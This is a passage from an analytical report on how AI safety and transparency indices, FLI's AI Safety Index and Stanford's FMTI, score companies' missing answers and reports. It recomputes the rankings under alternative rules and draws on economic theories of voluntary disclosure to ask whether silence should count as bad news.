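| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | -14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 |

The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the drop in the overall average. The other 11 points come from changes in which developers the index covered. The five developers that the team scored only in 2024 averaged 62.6. They included that year's top scorer, the partnership behind the coding model StarCoder, with 85. The four that the team scored only in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. None of these four had sent a report, so the team would have left them out under its 2024 rule.

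Under that rule, the 2025 average would have covered only the seven companies that submitted reports and would have been 54.1, less than four points below the earlier 58. The published 40.69 describes the industry better because it includes several important companies that did not cooperate, but it is not comparable with the 58.

Even the 6.1-point drop is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy. IBM and Writer made large gains, while the other seven companies fell by 14.6 points on average. Mistral fell furthest, but it sent its own report in 2024 and not in 2025. The team also switched to a different Mistral model, whose weights the company had not released.

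The test had become harder too. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine were unchanged. In 2024 a developer could earn a point by broadly describing its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Openness seems to have fallen at most of the nine companies, but the scores can't show by how much.

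The change in coverage mattered much less for the earlier rise from 37 to 58. The eight developers in both editions gained an average of 19 points on identical indicators, compared with 21 for the index as a whole. The bigger complication that time was that developers could add unpublished information.

### When a question does not apply

One of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s 2026 indicators is whether a company has reported to the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme set up by the G7 countries. FLI entered "No Submission" for six companies and added "Not based in G7 nation" for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The note could mean that the scheme was closed to these three, or only that they had less reason to join. FLI describes the scheme as open to organizations that develop advanced AI and mentions no rule about where they are based.

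FLI added no similar note for the EU's code of practice, where it recorded the same three companies as having "No public stance". It also did not excuse DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud for not signing the Seoul safety commitments, which Z.ai had signed.

A reviewer could count the missing G7 report against the Chinese companies, as with Meta, xAI and Mistral, or leave that indicator out for them. The choice has little effect on the grade. Suppose a reviewer weights the ten Information Sharing indicators equally and a company averages 1.0 on the other nine. The company gets 0.9 for the domain if the missing report counts as zero and 1.0 if the reviewer leaves the indicator out. The difference changes the overall score by less than 0.02.

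Blanks were a bigger problem in 2024. The FMTI result, which was missing for xAI and Z.ai, was one of only five indicators under Transparency & Communication. A reviewer who ignored the blank would have relied more on the other four indicators, while one who read it as secrecy would have marked both companies down. FLI had dropped this indicator by 2026.

Z.ai and xAI also had blanks for three of the four safety benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used in 2024, because no results were available for their models. Nothing in FLI's sheets suggests that the companies had withheld any. Z.ai scored lowest on TrustLLM, the only benchmark that covered all six companies. Yet it got 1.50 for Current Harms, ahead of Meta, which had results for all four benchmarks and got 1.18. Z.ai's survey claims about watermarking and privacy probably helped, so the blanks may not explain its lead.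 But the reviewers could criticise OpenAI for failing tests on which Z.ai and xAI had no results.

Several companies asked the FMTI team to mark some indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business models. Bommasani and colleagues write that their yes-or-no scoring did not allow this. Instead, a developer could earn points by saying it did not do the thing in question. Seven indicators covered data labour, the work of people who produce or label training data. Three developers said they used no outside workers for this, and apparently each earned all seven points.

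Giving three developers full credit raised the average score for data labour to 50 percent. The other 11 averaged 36 percent. If the three had scored zero, the overall average would have been about 29 percent. Full credit is the right choice in an index of disclosure, because a company with no outside data workers has no wages to report. But readers could easily mistake the 50 percent for evidence that companies were open about how they treat such workers.

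### Averaging over the answered questions

Ignoring a blank is fairly safe when the company had no say in it. If companies can choose which questions to leave blank, averaging only the answered ones lets them raise their scores by skipping hard questions.

Suppose an index has four questions, each worth up to 10 points, and a company would score 9 on outside testing, 7 on whistleblowing, 4 on safety staff and 2 on security spending.

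| What the company answers | Average over answered questions | Average with blanks as zero |
|---|---|---|
| All four questions | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All except spending | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Testing and whistleblowing | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Testing only | 9.0 | 2.3 |

A rival that scores 6 on all four questions averages 6.0. It ranks above the first company when both answer everything, but below it when the first company leaves out its spending, even though neither company has become any safer or less safe.

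Skipping a question raises a company's average whenever its answer would have scored below its average on the questions it did answer. Leaving the question out has the same effect as filling the blank with that average. This may be roughly right for a company that is good at most things and just prefers not to disclose its headcount, but it is far too generous to one that is hiding its weakest area.

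FLI's whistleblowing comparison can be used to test this on real companies. FLI rated each of the 29 items from 0 to 10 and gave 0 where it had no information. The last column below averages only the items on which a company scored above zero.

| Company | FLI's overall score | Items above zero | Average over those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 20 | 8.6 |
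| OpenAI | 5.4 | 20 | 8.5 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 16 | 8.9 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 6 | 2.8 |

Meta moves from fourth to second, although it has fewer items above zero than any of the three companies previously ahead of it. xAI's score rises fivefold. Leaving out every zero is an extreme version of the method, because some of the zeros probably mean that FLI found a policy and thought it inadequate. Z.ai and DeepSeek scored 0 on every item, so they would have no average and would drop out of the comparison.

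Z.ai's zeros also depend on how FLI interpreted a skipped section. Z.ai and Google DeepMind both replied that nothing had changed since the previous year. FLI told its reviewers that Z.ai had skipped the whistleblowing section, but it listed the company survey as the basis for Google DeepMind's 5.6. Z.ai's earlier answers may not have deserved any points. If they did, FLI treated the same reply as an answer from one company and a blank from the other.

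An index maker can reduce this problem by printing the number of answered questions next to each average, or by refusing to give an average to a company that answers too few. Neither measure removes the incentive to skip questions. Even if the index in the invented example required three answers out of four, the first company could skip the spending question and beat its rival.

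## How the scoring rule changes the rankings

Most companies keep their place in FLI's ranking no matter how FLI treats a missing survey. The few that move, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in Summer 2026, have almost the same score as a neighbour. The FMTI's ranking is far more sensitive to the scoring rule, because a missing report can affect all 100 indicators. Anthropic came fourth in the 2025 edition without submitting a report, and would have tied for last if the FMTI team had counted the missing report as zero.

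The recomputations below start from the published scores and change only how missing answers are scored. In FLI's index, a change in one domain's score moves the overall score by a sixth as much.

### The 2024 ranking

The table adds back the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2024 deduction in Transparency & Communication for the four companies that returned no survey. It shows the results for both possible sizes of the deduction, one step (0.05 overall) and a full point (0.17 overall), and assumes that all four companies lost the same amount. The domain scores are the ones FLI published.

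| Company | Published score | Step given back | Point given back | Silent companies get 0 in the domain | Domain left out for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (silent) | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 2.23 |
| Google DeepMind (silent) | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| OpenAI (silent) | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Z.ai (answered) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| xAI (answered) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
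| Meta (silent) | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

OpenAI's six domain scores add up to 7.92, an average of 1.32. Restoring a full point would raise the average to 1.49. Replacing its 0.88 for transparency with zero would instead lower the average to 1.17.

OpenAI stays third in every column. It would also stay third if FLI had penalised only OpenAI, since its 1.49 is below Google DeepMind's 1.55. A harsher penalty could not have moved it down to fourth, because falling to Z.ai's 1.11 would have required OpenAI to lose more than a full point in a domain where it had only 0.88 points to lose.

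Only Meta and xAI could change places. Meta was 0.10 behind xAI overall, equivalent to 0.6 in a single domain. A one-step deduction is too small to explain that gap, but a full-point deduction could. We can't tell whether it did, because FLI published Meta's transparency score of 0 but not the grade before the deduction. If FLI took off a full point, the reviewers' average for Meta could have been anything from 0 to 1.0. Meta would have beaten xAI only if that average was above about 0.6, a little below a D-.

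The small discrepancy in Meta's total may come from a hidden transparency score of -0.1. If so, Meta's transparency grade was 0.9 before a full-point deduction. Without that deduction, Meta would have scored 0.82 overall and placed fifth, but the discrepancy is weak evidence of such a score.

Leaving out the transparency domain puts Meta well ahead of xAI, at 0.80 to 0.45. This greatly overstates the survey's effect, because it also removes the credit xAI got for supporting SB 1047 and the marks Meta lost for dismissing extreme risks and lobbying against that bill and the EU's AI Act.

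The survey can explain only part of the change. xAI scored 2.23 in the domain and Meta scored 0. The deduction can account for at most 1.0 of that difference, so at least 1.23 must come from the reviewers' own grades. Leaving out the domain turns xAI's overall lead of 0.10 into a deficit of 0.35, and the deduction can explain at most 0.17 of that 0.45 swing.

FLI's abandoned bonus for smaller companies gives a further clue about the size of the deduction. FLI described the bonus once as a third of a point and once as a third of a step, and wrote that dropping it made no difference to the ranking. A third of a point on the overall score would have lifted Z.ai from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI, while a third of a step would have lifted it only to 1.21. FLI's remark therefore fits the smaller bonus, unless FLI had meant to add it in one domain only. This makes it somewhat more likely than the wording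 alone suggests that FLI deducted one step, rather than using "step" loosely for a full point. The grades are still easier to explain with a full-point deduction.

### Winter 2025 and Summer 2026

The survey engagement indicator, which replaced the deduction, could add up to 0.07 to a company's overall score if a reviewer weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally. The last column of the table adds that 0.07 back to the scores of the four companies that did not answer the survey in 2026. The scores are from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

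| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer 2026 with 0.07 given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | -0.01 | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | -0.03 | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) | -0.07 | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 1.10 (6th, silent) | 1.32 (4th) | +0.22 | 1.32 (4th) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | -0.24 | 0.88 (6th) |
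| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8th, silent) | 0.87 (6th, silent) | -0.11 | 0.94 (5th) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th, silent) | -0.52 | 0.72 (7th) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7th, silent) | 0.47 (8th, silent) | -0.55 | 0.54 (8th) |
| Mistral | Not covered | 0.33 (9th, silent) | | 0.40 (9th) |

Z.ai, which answered the questionnaire, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. A change of 0.06 in one domain score would cancel that lead. If five reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer could cause that change by moving one company's grade a single step. FLI also rounds its totals to two decimals, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.02.

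Leaving the engagement indicator out for both companies would also reverse their order. Both got a D for Information Sharing. Alibaba Cloud got an F for engagement, so if the reviewers gave Z.ai an A+, Z.ai must have done worse on the other nine indicators. With equal weights, Z.ai would drop to about 0.82 and Alibaba Cloud would rise to about 0.89. Fifth place in 2026 may therefore have depended on the survey, though a gap this small could have had almost any cause.

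No other pair of companies is as close as Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Even if not answering had lowered each company's grade by a full point in one domain, restoring that point would raise Alibaba Cloud to 1.04, xAI to 0.82, DeepSeek to 0.64 and Mistral to 0.50, and only Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would change places.

In Winter 2025 the scores in the middle of the table were closer. Meta was 0.02 behind Z.ai and 0.07 behind xAI, both of which had answered the survey. With 0.07 added back, Meta would have scored 1.17, so answering the survey could have moved it from sixth place to a tie with xAI for fourth.

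In both of these editions, every company that answered the survey ranked above every company that did not, but this does not establish that answering brings a good rank. The lowest-ranked company that answered led the highest-ranked one that did not by only 0.02 in Winter 2025 and 0.01 in Summer 2026. The 2024 order was nearly the reverse, and none of its three leaders answered. The top three's lead over the rest is also far too large for the indicator to have produced.

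### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

xAI stopped answering in 2026 and fell from fourth to seventh. Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth. The coincidence invites the reading that FLI rewarded one and punished the other for the survey, but the numbers do not support it.

xAI lost 0.52, and the engagement indicator could account for at most about 0.07 of that. With the 0.07 back, xAI would have stayed seventh. DeepSeek lost slightly more, 0.55, although it was silent in both editions. Z.ai lost 0.24 while answering both times.

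Not answering the survey could have hurt xAI in a second way. Its earlier answers had covered whistleblowing, which makes up most of the Governance & Accountability domain, and its grade in that domain fell from a D to an F. FLI publishes only letter grades for the domains in these two editions, but it seems to round down, so a D means a score from 1.0 to just under 1.3 and an F means a score below 0.7. The governance score therefore fell by at most 1.3, which would lower the overall score by at most 0.22. Information Sharing fell from a C to a D, again by at most 1.3.

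If not answering the questionnaire caused all of both falls, and both were as large as the letter grades allow, xAI would have scored about 1.08 by answering. That would have put it fifth, still well behind Meta's 1.32. Even on this extreme assumption, not answering cannot explain why xAI lost fourth place to Meta, though it might have lowered xAI's rank by a place or two.

Meta would have come fourth in 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88. It also did not need the survey to rank fourth. Its D+ for Information Sharing means a score below 1.7, which adds less than 0.29 to its total. Even with a zero for the entire domain, Meta would have had more than 1.03 and stayed ahead of Z.ai.

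The Future of Life Institute gives other reasons for the two companies' grades, which the table sets out by domain.

| Domain | xAI, Winter to Summer | Reasons given for xAI in 2026 | Meta, Winter to Summer | Reasons given for Meta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D to D- | No data on its models' ability to do AI research, weak methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, a Grok 4 model that had got worse | D to D+ | More internal and external testing, though none on manipulation |
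| Current Harms | F to F | Reports that people used Grok to create sexual images, including of minors | D+ to D- | Child-safety cases, including a $375 million jury finding, and sexual companion chatbots |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ to D | No defined decision-maker, audit or oversight body, so that thresholds do not bind | D+ to C- | Strong threat modelling, but weak on chemical and biological risks |
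| Existential Safety | F to F | Little evidence that the company engages with the subject | F to F | First signs that it engages with the subject |
| Governance & Accountability | D to F | No published whistleblower policy, and little other evidence | D to D+ | Policy details shared in the survey, offset by a non-disparagement agreement that Meta enforces |
| Information Sharing | C to D | Little to say on policy beyond Musk's support for SB 1047, no published rules for model behaviour | D- to D+ | A changed attitude to AI risk after a reshuffle of its leaders, despite a weak disclosure record |

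For Meta, only the whistleblowing reason in this list clearly comes from the survey. Meta's net gain of 0.22 reflects improvements in four domains and a decline in Current Harms. The engagement indicator could account for at most a third of that gain.

The reviewers also graded some domains lower for most companies. In Risk Assessment, six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions got a lower grade in 2026, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had answered the questionnaire both times. Only Meta's grade rose. Part of xAI's fall therefore comes from this wider drop in grades.

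The panel had also changed, from eight reviewers in Winter 2025 to seven in Summer 2026, because two left and one joined. If the two who left had graded a company one point higher than the other six did in every domain, their departure alone would have lowered its overall score by 0.25, about as much as Z.ai lost. This example assumes that every reviewer grades every domain, which is not the case, and outsiders cannot test whether anything like it happened.

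### Missing reports in the FMTI

A company that writes its own FMTI report can use it to disclose new information. Wan and colleagues report that developers in the 2024 edition made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that the team had also scored in 2023 published something new.

Those disclosures added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which would otherwise have been about 44 instead of 58. New information made up roughly half of all points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Without it, AI21 Labs would have scored about 38 instead of 75.

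The December 2025 rankings differ considerably under three ways of handling the six missing reports. Under the published rule, companies are scored on reports that the index team prepared. Another rule would give zero to any company that sent nothing, and the 2024 rule would leave those companies out. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba are from Stanford CRFM.

| Company | Score | Rank as published | Rank if no report means zero | Rank if absent companies are left out |
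|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic (no report) | 46 | 4 | Tied for last | None |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (no report) | 32 | 8 | Tied for last | None |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 7 | 7 (last) |
| Alibaba (no report) | 26 | 10 | Tied for last | None |
| Mistral (no report) | 18 | 11 | Tied for last | None |
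| Midjourney (no report) | 14 | Tied 12 | Tied for last | None |
| xAI (no report) | 14 | Tied 12 | Tied for last | None |

Anthropic finished ahead of four companies that had written their own reports. DeepSeek also beat Meta by one point. If the team had used its 2024 rule, Meta would have come last and Anthropic would not have appeared, so Google would have looked like the most open of the large developers.

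Anthropic might have done better still. If none of its 27 "proprietary" replies earned a point, it could have scored at most 73 without disclosing that information, one point above Writer. Even with the fullest report it was willing to write, it would therefore have placed between second and fourth.

The seven submitters averaged 54.1 points (379 divided by 7), and the six companies that submitted nothing averaged 25.0 (150 divided by 6). IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for most of this 29-point gap. The other four submitters, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.5, only 11.5 points more than the non-submitters.

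Companies that are willing to write a report may already be more open than those that aren't. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators on which a company can score only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights, code or terms of use. The team could find these without the company's help. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5, so the others were somewhat less open even where a report could not affect the score.

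This allows a rough split of the 29-point gap. The companies without reports earned 76 percent as many points as the submitters on those six indicators. At the same rate on all 100, they would have averaged about 41. On that assumption, lower openness explains about 13 points of the gap and missing reports explain the other 16. The 16 points are close to the 14.2 that new disclosures added in 2024, which is somewhat reassuring. But six indicators are a small sample, and openness about terms of use may be a poor guide to openness about training data.

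The effect of a missing report also differs by subject. On 59 percent of the indicators about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. The figure was 17 percent for indicators about the model itself and 22 percent for those about its use after release. These indicators total about 33 of the 100, and 20 of them are about what goes into a model. Safety resourcing would fall in the same group if the team scored it directly, because outsiders can rarely find out about it either.

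Two of the six absent companies, Anthropic and DeepSeek, corrected the team's drafts. They averaged 39 points, while the other four averaged 18. The team would probably have underrated Anthropic and DeepSeek if it had published its first drafts, but two companies are too few to tell by how much.

### Bounds for a missing safety headcount

A missing safety headcount is harder to handle than a missing survey or report because nobody outside the company can reasonably estimate it. An index maker can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest scores a company could have across all possible values of the missing answer. If one company's lowest score is above another's highest, the first ranks higher whatever the answer is.

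A hypothetical index scores five firms out of 100, with 80 points for practices that outsiders can check and 20 for safety staffing. A firm earns one staffing point for each percent of its technical staff who work on safety, up to 20 percent. Firms Q and S do not report their percentage.

| Firm | Checkable practices (of 80) | Safety share of staff | Blank counts as zero | Blank filled with the average | Blank left out | Bounds |
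|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 12% | 72 (1st) | 72 (2nd) | 72 (2nd) | 72 |
| Q | 66 | Missing | 66 (2nd) | 73 (1st) | 82.5 (1st) | 66 to 86 |
| R | 50 | 6% | 56 (3rd) | 56 (3rd) | 56 (3rd) | 56 |
| S | 40 | Missing | 40 (4th) | 47 (4th) | 50 (4th) | 40 to 60 |
| T | 30 | 3% | 33 (5th) | 33 (5th) | 33 (5th) | 33 |

Filling in the missing answers with the average of 12, 6 and 3 gives Q and S seven points each. If the question is left out, they are scored on the 80 checkable points alone, so Q's 66 becomes 82.5 percent and S's 40 becomes 50 percent.

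Third, fourth and fifth place are the same under all three rules, while P and Q trade first and second. S could still be ahead of R, though, because its score could be as high as 60 points. It would overtake R if more than 16 percent of its technical staff worked on safety. The three rules agree only because each treats S's share as lower than that. Leaving the question out, for instance, has the same effect as giving S 10 points for staffing.

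Some of the order holds for every possible answer. T is last, since its 33 points are below the lowest score S could have. P and Q are both ahead of R and S, because Q has at least 66 points and S has at most 60. The other two comparisons remain open. Q passes P if its share is above 6 percent, and S passes R if its share is above 16 percent. The highest reported share is 12 percent, so a reader who thinks 16 percent is implausible can reasonably keep R ahead, but the index maker should label that as a judgement about S.

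The same calculation works on FLI's real scores. If FLI had added safety staffing to Existential Safety in 2026 as a fifth, equally weighted indicator, the staffing grade would have made up a fifth of that domain's score and a thirtieth of the overall score. Anthropic's D+ in that domain means a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so an A+ for staffing would have raised its overall score by up to 0.10, and an F would have lowered it by up to 0.06. The table treats the staffing grade as unknown for all nine companies, including Z.ai, whose "10+" is too vague to grade.

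| Company | Published in 2026 | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.76 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.22 | 2.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could change places, as they could under almost any change to the rules. Mistral could narrowly pass DeepSeek if it had an outstanding safety team and DeepSeek had none. The top four would keep their order whatever their headcounts. FLI sets no fixed weights, so a reviewer who gave staffing more weight than the other indicators would widen these ranges, but staffing would have to dominate the domain to close the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

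This stability arises because one indicator has little weight in a total of 38. If the nine companies were ranked by safety headcount alone, no place would be stable. Z.ai reports having at least ten safety staff. Every other company could have any number from zero to its entire technical staff, so the bounds do not put any company ahead of another.

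## Whether silence should count as bad news

A reader could narrow those bounds by treating silence as evidence. If a company with a large safety team would want people to know about it, a company that withholds the number probably has a small one. Two economists worked out this argument in 1981. It is the best case for giving a missing answer the lowest possible score, but its premises only partly fit safety headcounts.

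### The argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller can profit by keeping quiet about a product's quality. In one example, a monopolist sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number on the box, a minimum such as "at least three", or nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with any apples in it would have said so. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

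Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when something is missing.

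Applied to safety headcounts, the argument has four premises:

1. The company knows its own figure, and readers know that it does.
2. The company can state the figure at no cost, and cannot get away with a false one.
3. The company benefits when readers think its safety team is larger.
4. Readers notice a missing figure and assume the worst about it.

In an invented example of the argument, readers know that four firms have 120, 40, 16 and 4 safety staff, but not which firm has which number.

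| Firms still silent | Readers' estimate for each silent firm | Firm that gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| K (120), L (40), M (16), N (4) | 45 | K |
| L, M, N | 20 | L |
| M, N | 10 | M |
| N | 4 | None |

If all four stay silent, readers can only give each the average, 45. K therefore gains by announcing its 120. The average for the other three then falls to 20, so L gains by announcing its 40, and M follows for the same reason. N gains nothing by speaking, because readers already know that it has 4. Economists call this unravelling. Once it has finished, an index maker can correctly score silence as the worst value.

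The worst value here is 4 because readers know that no firm has fewer. Buyers in Grossman's model assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, which need not be zero. OpenAI has given FLI the names of two leaders and a list of safety teams and projects. A fully sceptical reader would assume it has the smallest staff that could run those teams and projects and write its published safety research, which is well above zero. The same reader would take Z.ai's "10+" to mean exactly ten, since a company with eleven could have written "11+".

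### Whether companies know the number

A company that knows its total headcount may never have counted its safety staff. If it spreads safety work across product teams, it would first have to decide who qualifies. When a company leaves the question blank, readers can't tell whether it has never counted or has counted and dislikes the result.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not help competitors. One of them depends on this uncertainty. Suppose there are eight firms, two with each of the headcounts above, and one firm in each pair has never counted its safety staff. The four uncounted firms are silent because they have nothing to report, and they average 45. If the counted firms with 16 and 4 also stay silent, the six silent firms average about 33. The counted firm with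 16 then looks about twice as large as it is, while the counted firms with 120 and 40 still gain by disclosing. Unravelling therefore stops halfway, and scoring every silent firm as 4 would give four of the six a score far below their true headcount.

Not keeping the figure is a decent excuse for a company without separate safety teams. It is a weaker one for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which named their teams in 2026 and needed to give only an approximate number for each. An index maker could test the excuse by adding "we do not keep this figure" as an option on the form. If a company chose that option, its own staff could contradict the claim.

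### Whether they can prove it, and at what cost

In Grossman's model, sellers can't lie because buyers can check their claims. A jeweller who overstates a diamond's weight has to take it back once somebody weighs it. The Future of Life Institute has no such check on companies' answers and lists this among the main weaknesses of its index. If N could falsely claim 40 safety staff without being caught, L's true claim of 40 would no longer set it apart, and L would have less reason to answer.

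Loose definitions make staffing claims harder to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. "Safety researcher" is less vague, but FLI's definition still lets companies count quite different groups. Grossman's remedy for qualities that buyers cannot check is a guarantee against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. Safety staffing has no obvious equivalent. The nearest substitute is probably an outside auditor who checks the total against the payroll.

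A company can state its headcount in a minute, but doing so can cause problems later. Rivals could learn where the company is investing, and recruiters could learn which teams to hire from. OpenAI and Google have faced wrongful-death suits over their chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use a small safety headcount against the company. A published figure also makes later cuts visible, and can suggest cuts that may not have happened, as Z.ai's figures do.

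In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Suppose disclosing is as bad for each of the four firms as having readers lower their estimate of its staff by 15. K still gains by disclosing, since 120 minus 15 is 105. L gets 25 by disclosing and 20 by staying silent, so it discloses too. M would get 1 by disclosing, which is less than the lowest estimate readers could give it, so M and N both stay silent and readers estimate 10 for each. Silence is still bad news, but less bad than the lowest score implies. If the index maker gives both firms a 4, it penalizes M for a disclosure cost unrelated to safety.

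Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the temptation to hide bad quality as strong as possible. FLI's index comes out about twice a year, which gives a company a reason to answer, because it can build a reputation for doing so, but also a reason to stay silent, because its first answer becomes a baseline that it has to explain in every later edition.

### Whether they care how readers judge them

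Grossman's seller gets a higher price for every extra apple that buyers believe is in the box. AI companies gain much less when people believe they have more safety staff. FLI does not score headcount, and even if it did, a perfect grade would barely raise a company's overall score. Few customers are likely to choose a chatbot because its developer has a large safety team.

Companies seem to care about avoiding the bottom of a ranking. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 transparency ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for very high ones. If so, a company with a secure place near the top of FLI's table would have little reason to disclose a sensitive number. Meta, which ranked sixth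 of eight before it answered, had more to gain.

### Why the leading companies name teams but not numbers

The argument predicts, with or without a cost, that the firms with the most safety staff speak first and those with the fewest stay silent. FLI's record is nearly the opposite. Only Z.ai and xAI have given headcounts, and neither has ever ranked above fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given none. Their published research suggests that these three probably have the largest safety teams, though outsiders cannot be sure.

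One explanation is that the leaders have more to lose. Rivals are probably keener to hire their safety researchers, and journalists would follow any change in the number more closely.

A company may also stay silent because readers already think well of it. Suppose readers assume firm K has 150 safety staff because it publishes so many papers. K's actual figure of 120 is the highest of the four, but announcing it would lower their estimate. K does best to name its teams, which supports the good impression, and leave out the number. This explanation keeps most of the 1981 argument, because the withheld number is still worse than what readers believe, though it may be better than every other company's.

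A harsher explanation is that the teams are embarrassingly small, either in absolute terms or as a share of a staff of thousands. The record doesn't rule this out. All three explanations would lead to the same answers on FLI's form, so scoring the blank as an F assumes the harshest one without evidence for it, while ignoring the blank assumes that the company had an innocent reason.

### An experiment on how people read silence

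The remaining premise is that readers assume the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a two-player game. In each round, the sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

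This setup meets the other premises by design. The sender always knows the number, reporting is free and truthful, and a higher guess earns the sender more money. In theory, only senders with a 1 should leave a blank, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see a blank. A receiver who didn't consider the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of the five numbers.

Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about blanks, which made withholding worthwhile. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when they see a blank, a sender with a 2 gains by withholding it, while a sender with a 3 does better to report it.

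Readers of a safety index get no feedback, because the true headcount is never revealed. Their task is also harder than that of the receivers in the experiment, who knew that the sender had a number. So the experiment gives some reason to expect that companies can leave the question blank without readers thinking much less of them. It also gives index makers a reason to draw attention to missing answers, since many readers will otherwise give them too little weight.

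The comparison is limited because a company's communications staff are not players in a laboratory game, and FLI's reviewers are specialists who know that companies choose what to disclose. Some reviewers may read too much into a blank answer rather than too little.

### Objections to penalties

An index maker might mark silence down because it believes silent companies are worse, or because it wants them to answer. The failed premises weaken the first reason more than the second. A rule that gives every missing answer the lowest score can be inaccurate and still be useful, because an honest answer then never scores lower than a blank. FLI's fixed deduction in 2024 did not guarantee this. But an index maker that uses the rule to encourage answers should tell readers that the low score is a penalty rather than an estimate.

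Critics can object that penalties are unfair to companies under other legal systems. Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators, and they may have told a government things they haven't told FLI. FLI's notes to reviewers on Chinese regulation partly address this. The objection has some force for questions about published policies but less for headcount, on which American companies have disclosed just as little, and Z.ai's answers show that Chinese law does not prevent a reply. In the FMTI, Wan and colleagues found only a slight advantage for American companies, mostly on what happens after a model's release, such as policies on how people may use it.

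Small companies have a related complaint, since a questionnaire takes up a larger share of their staff's time. But two of the smaller companies in the FMTI, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third in 2025, and Z.ai managed FLI's long first survey. An approximate headcount takes far less work than either form. Comparing raw headcounts is what would be unfair to small firms, and asking for the share of technical staff would mostly solve that.

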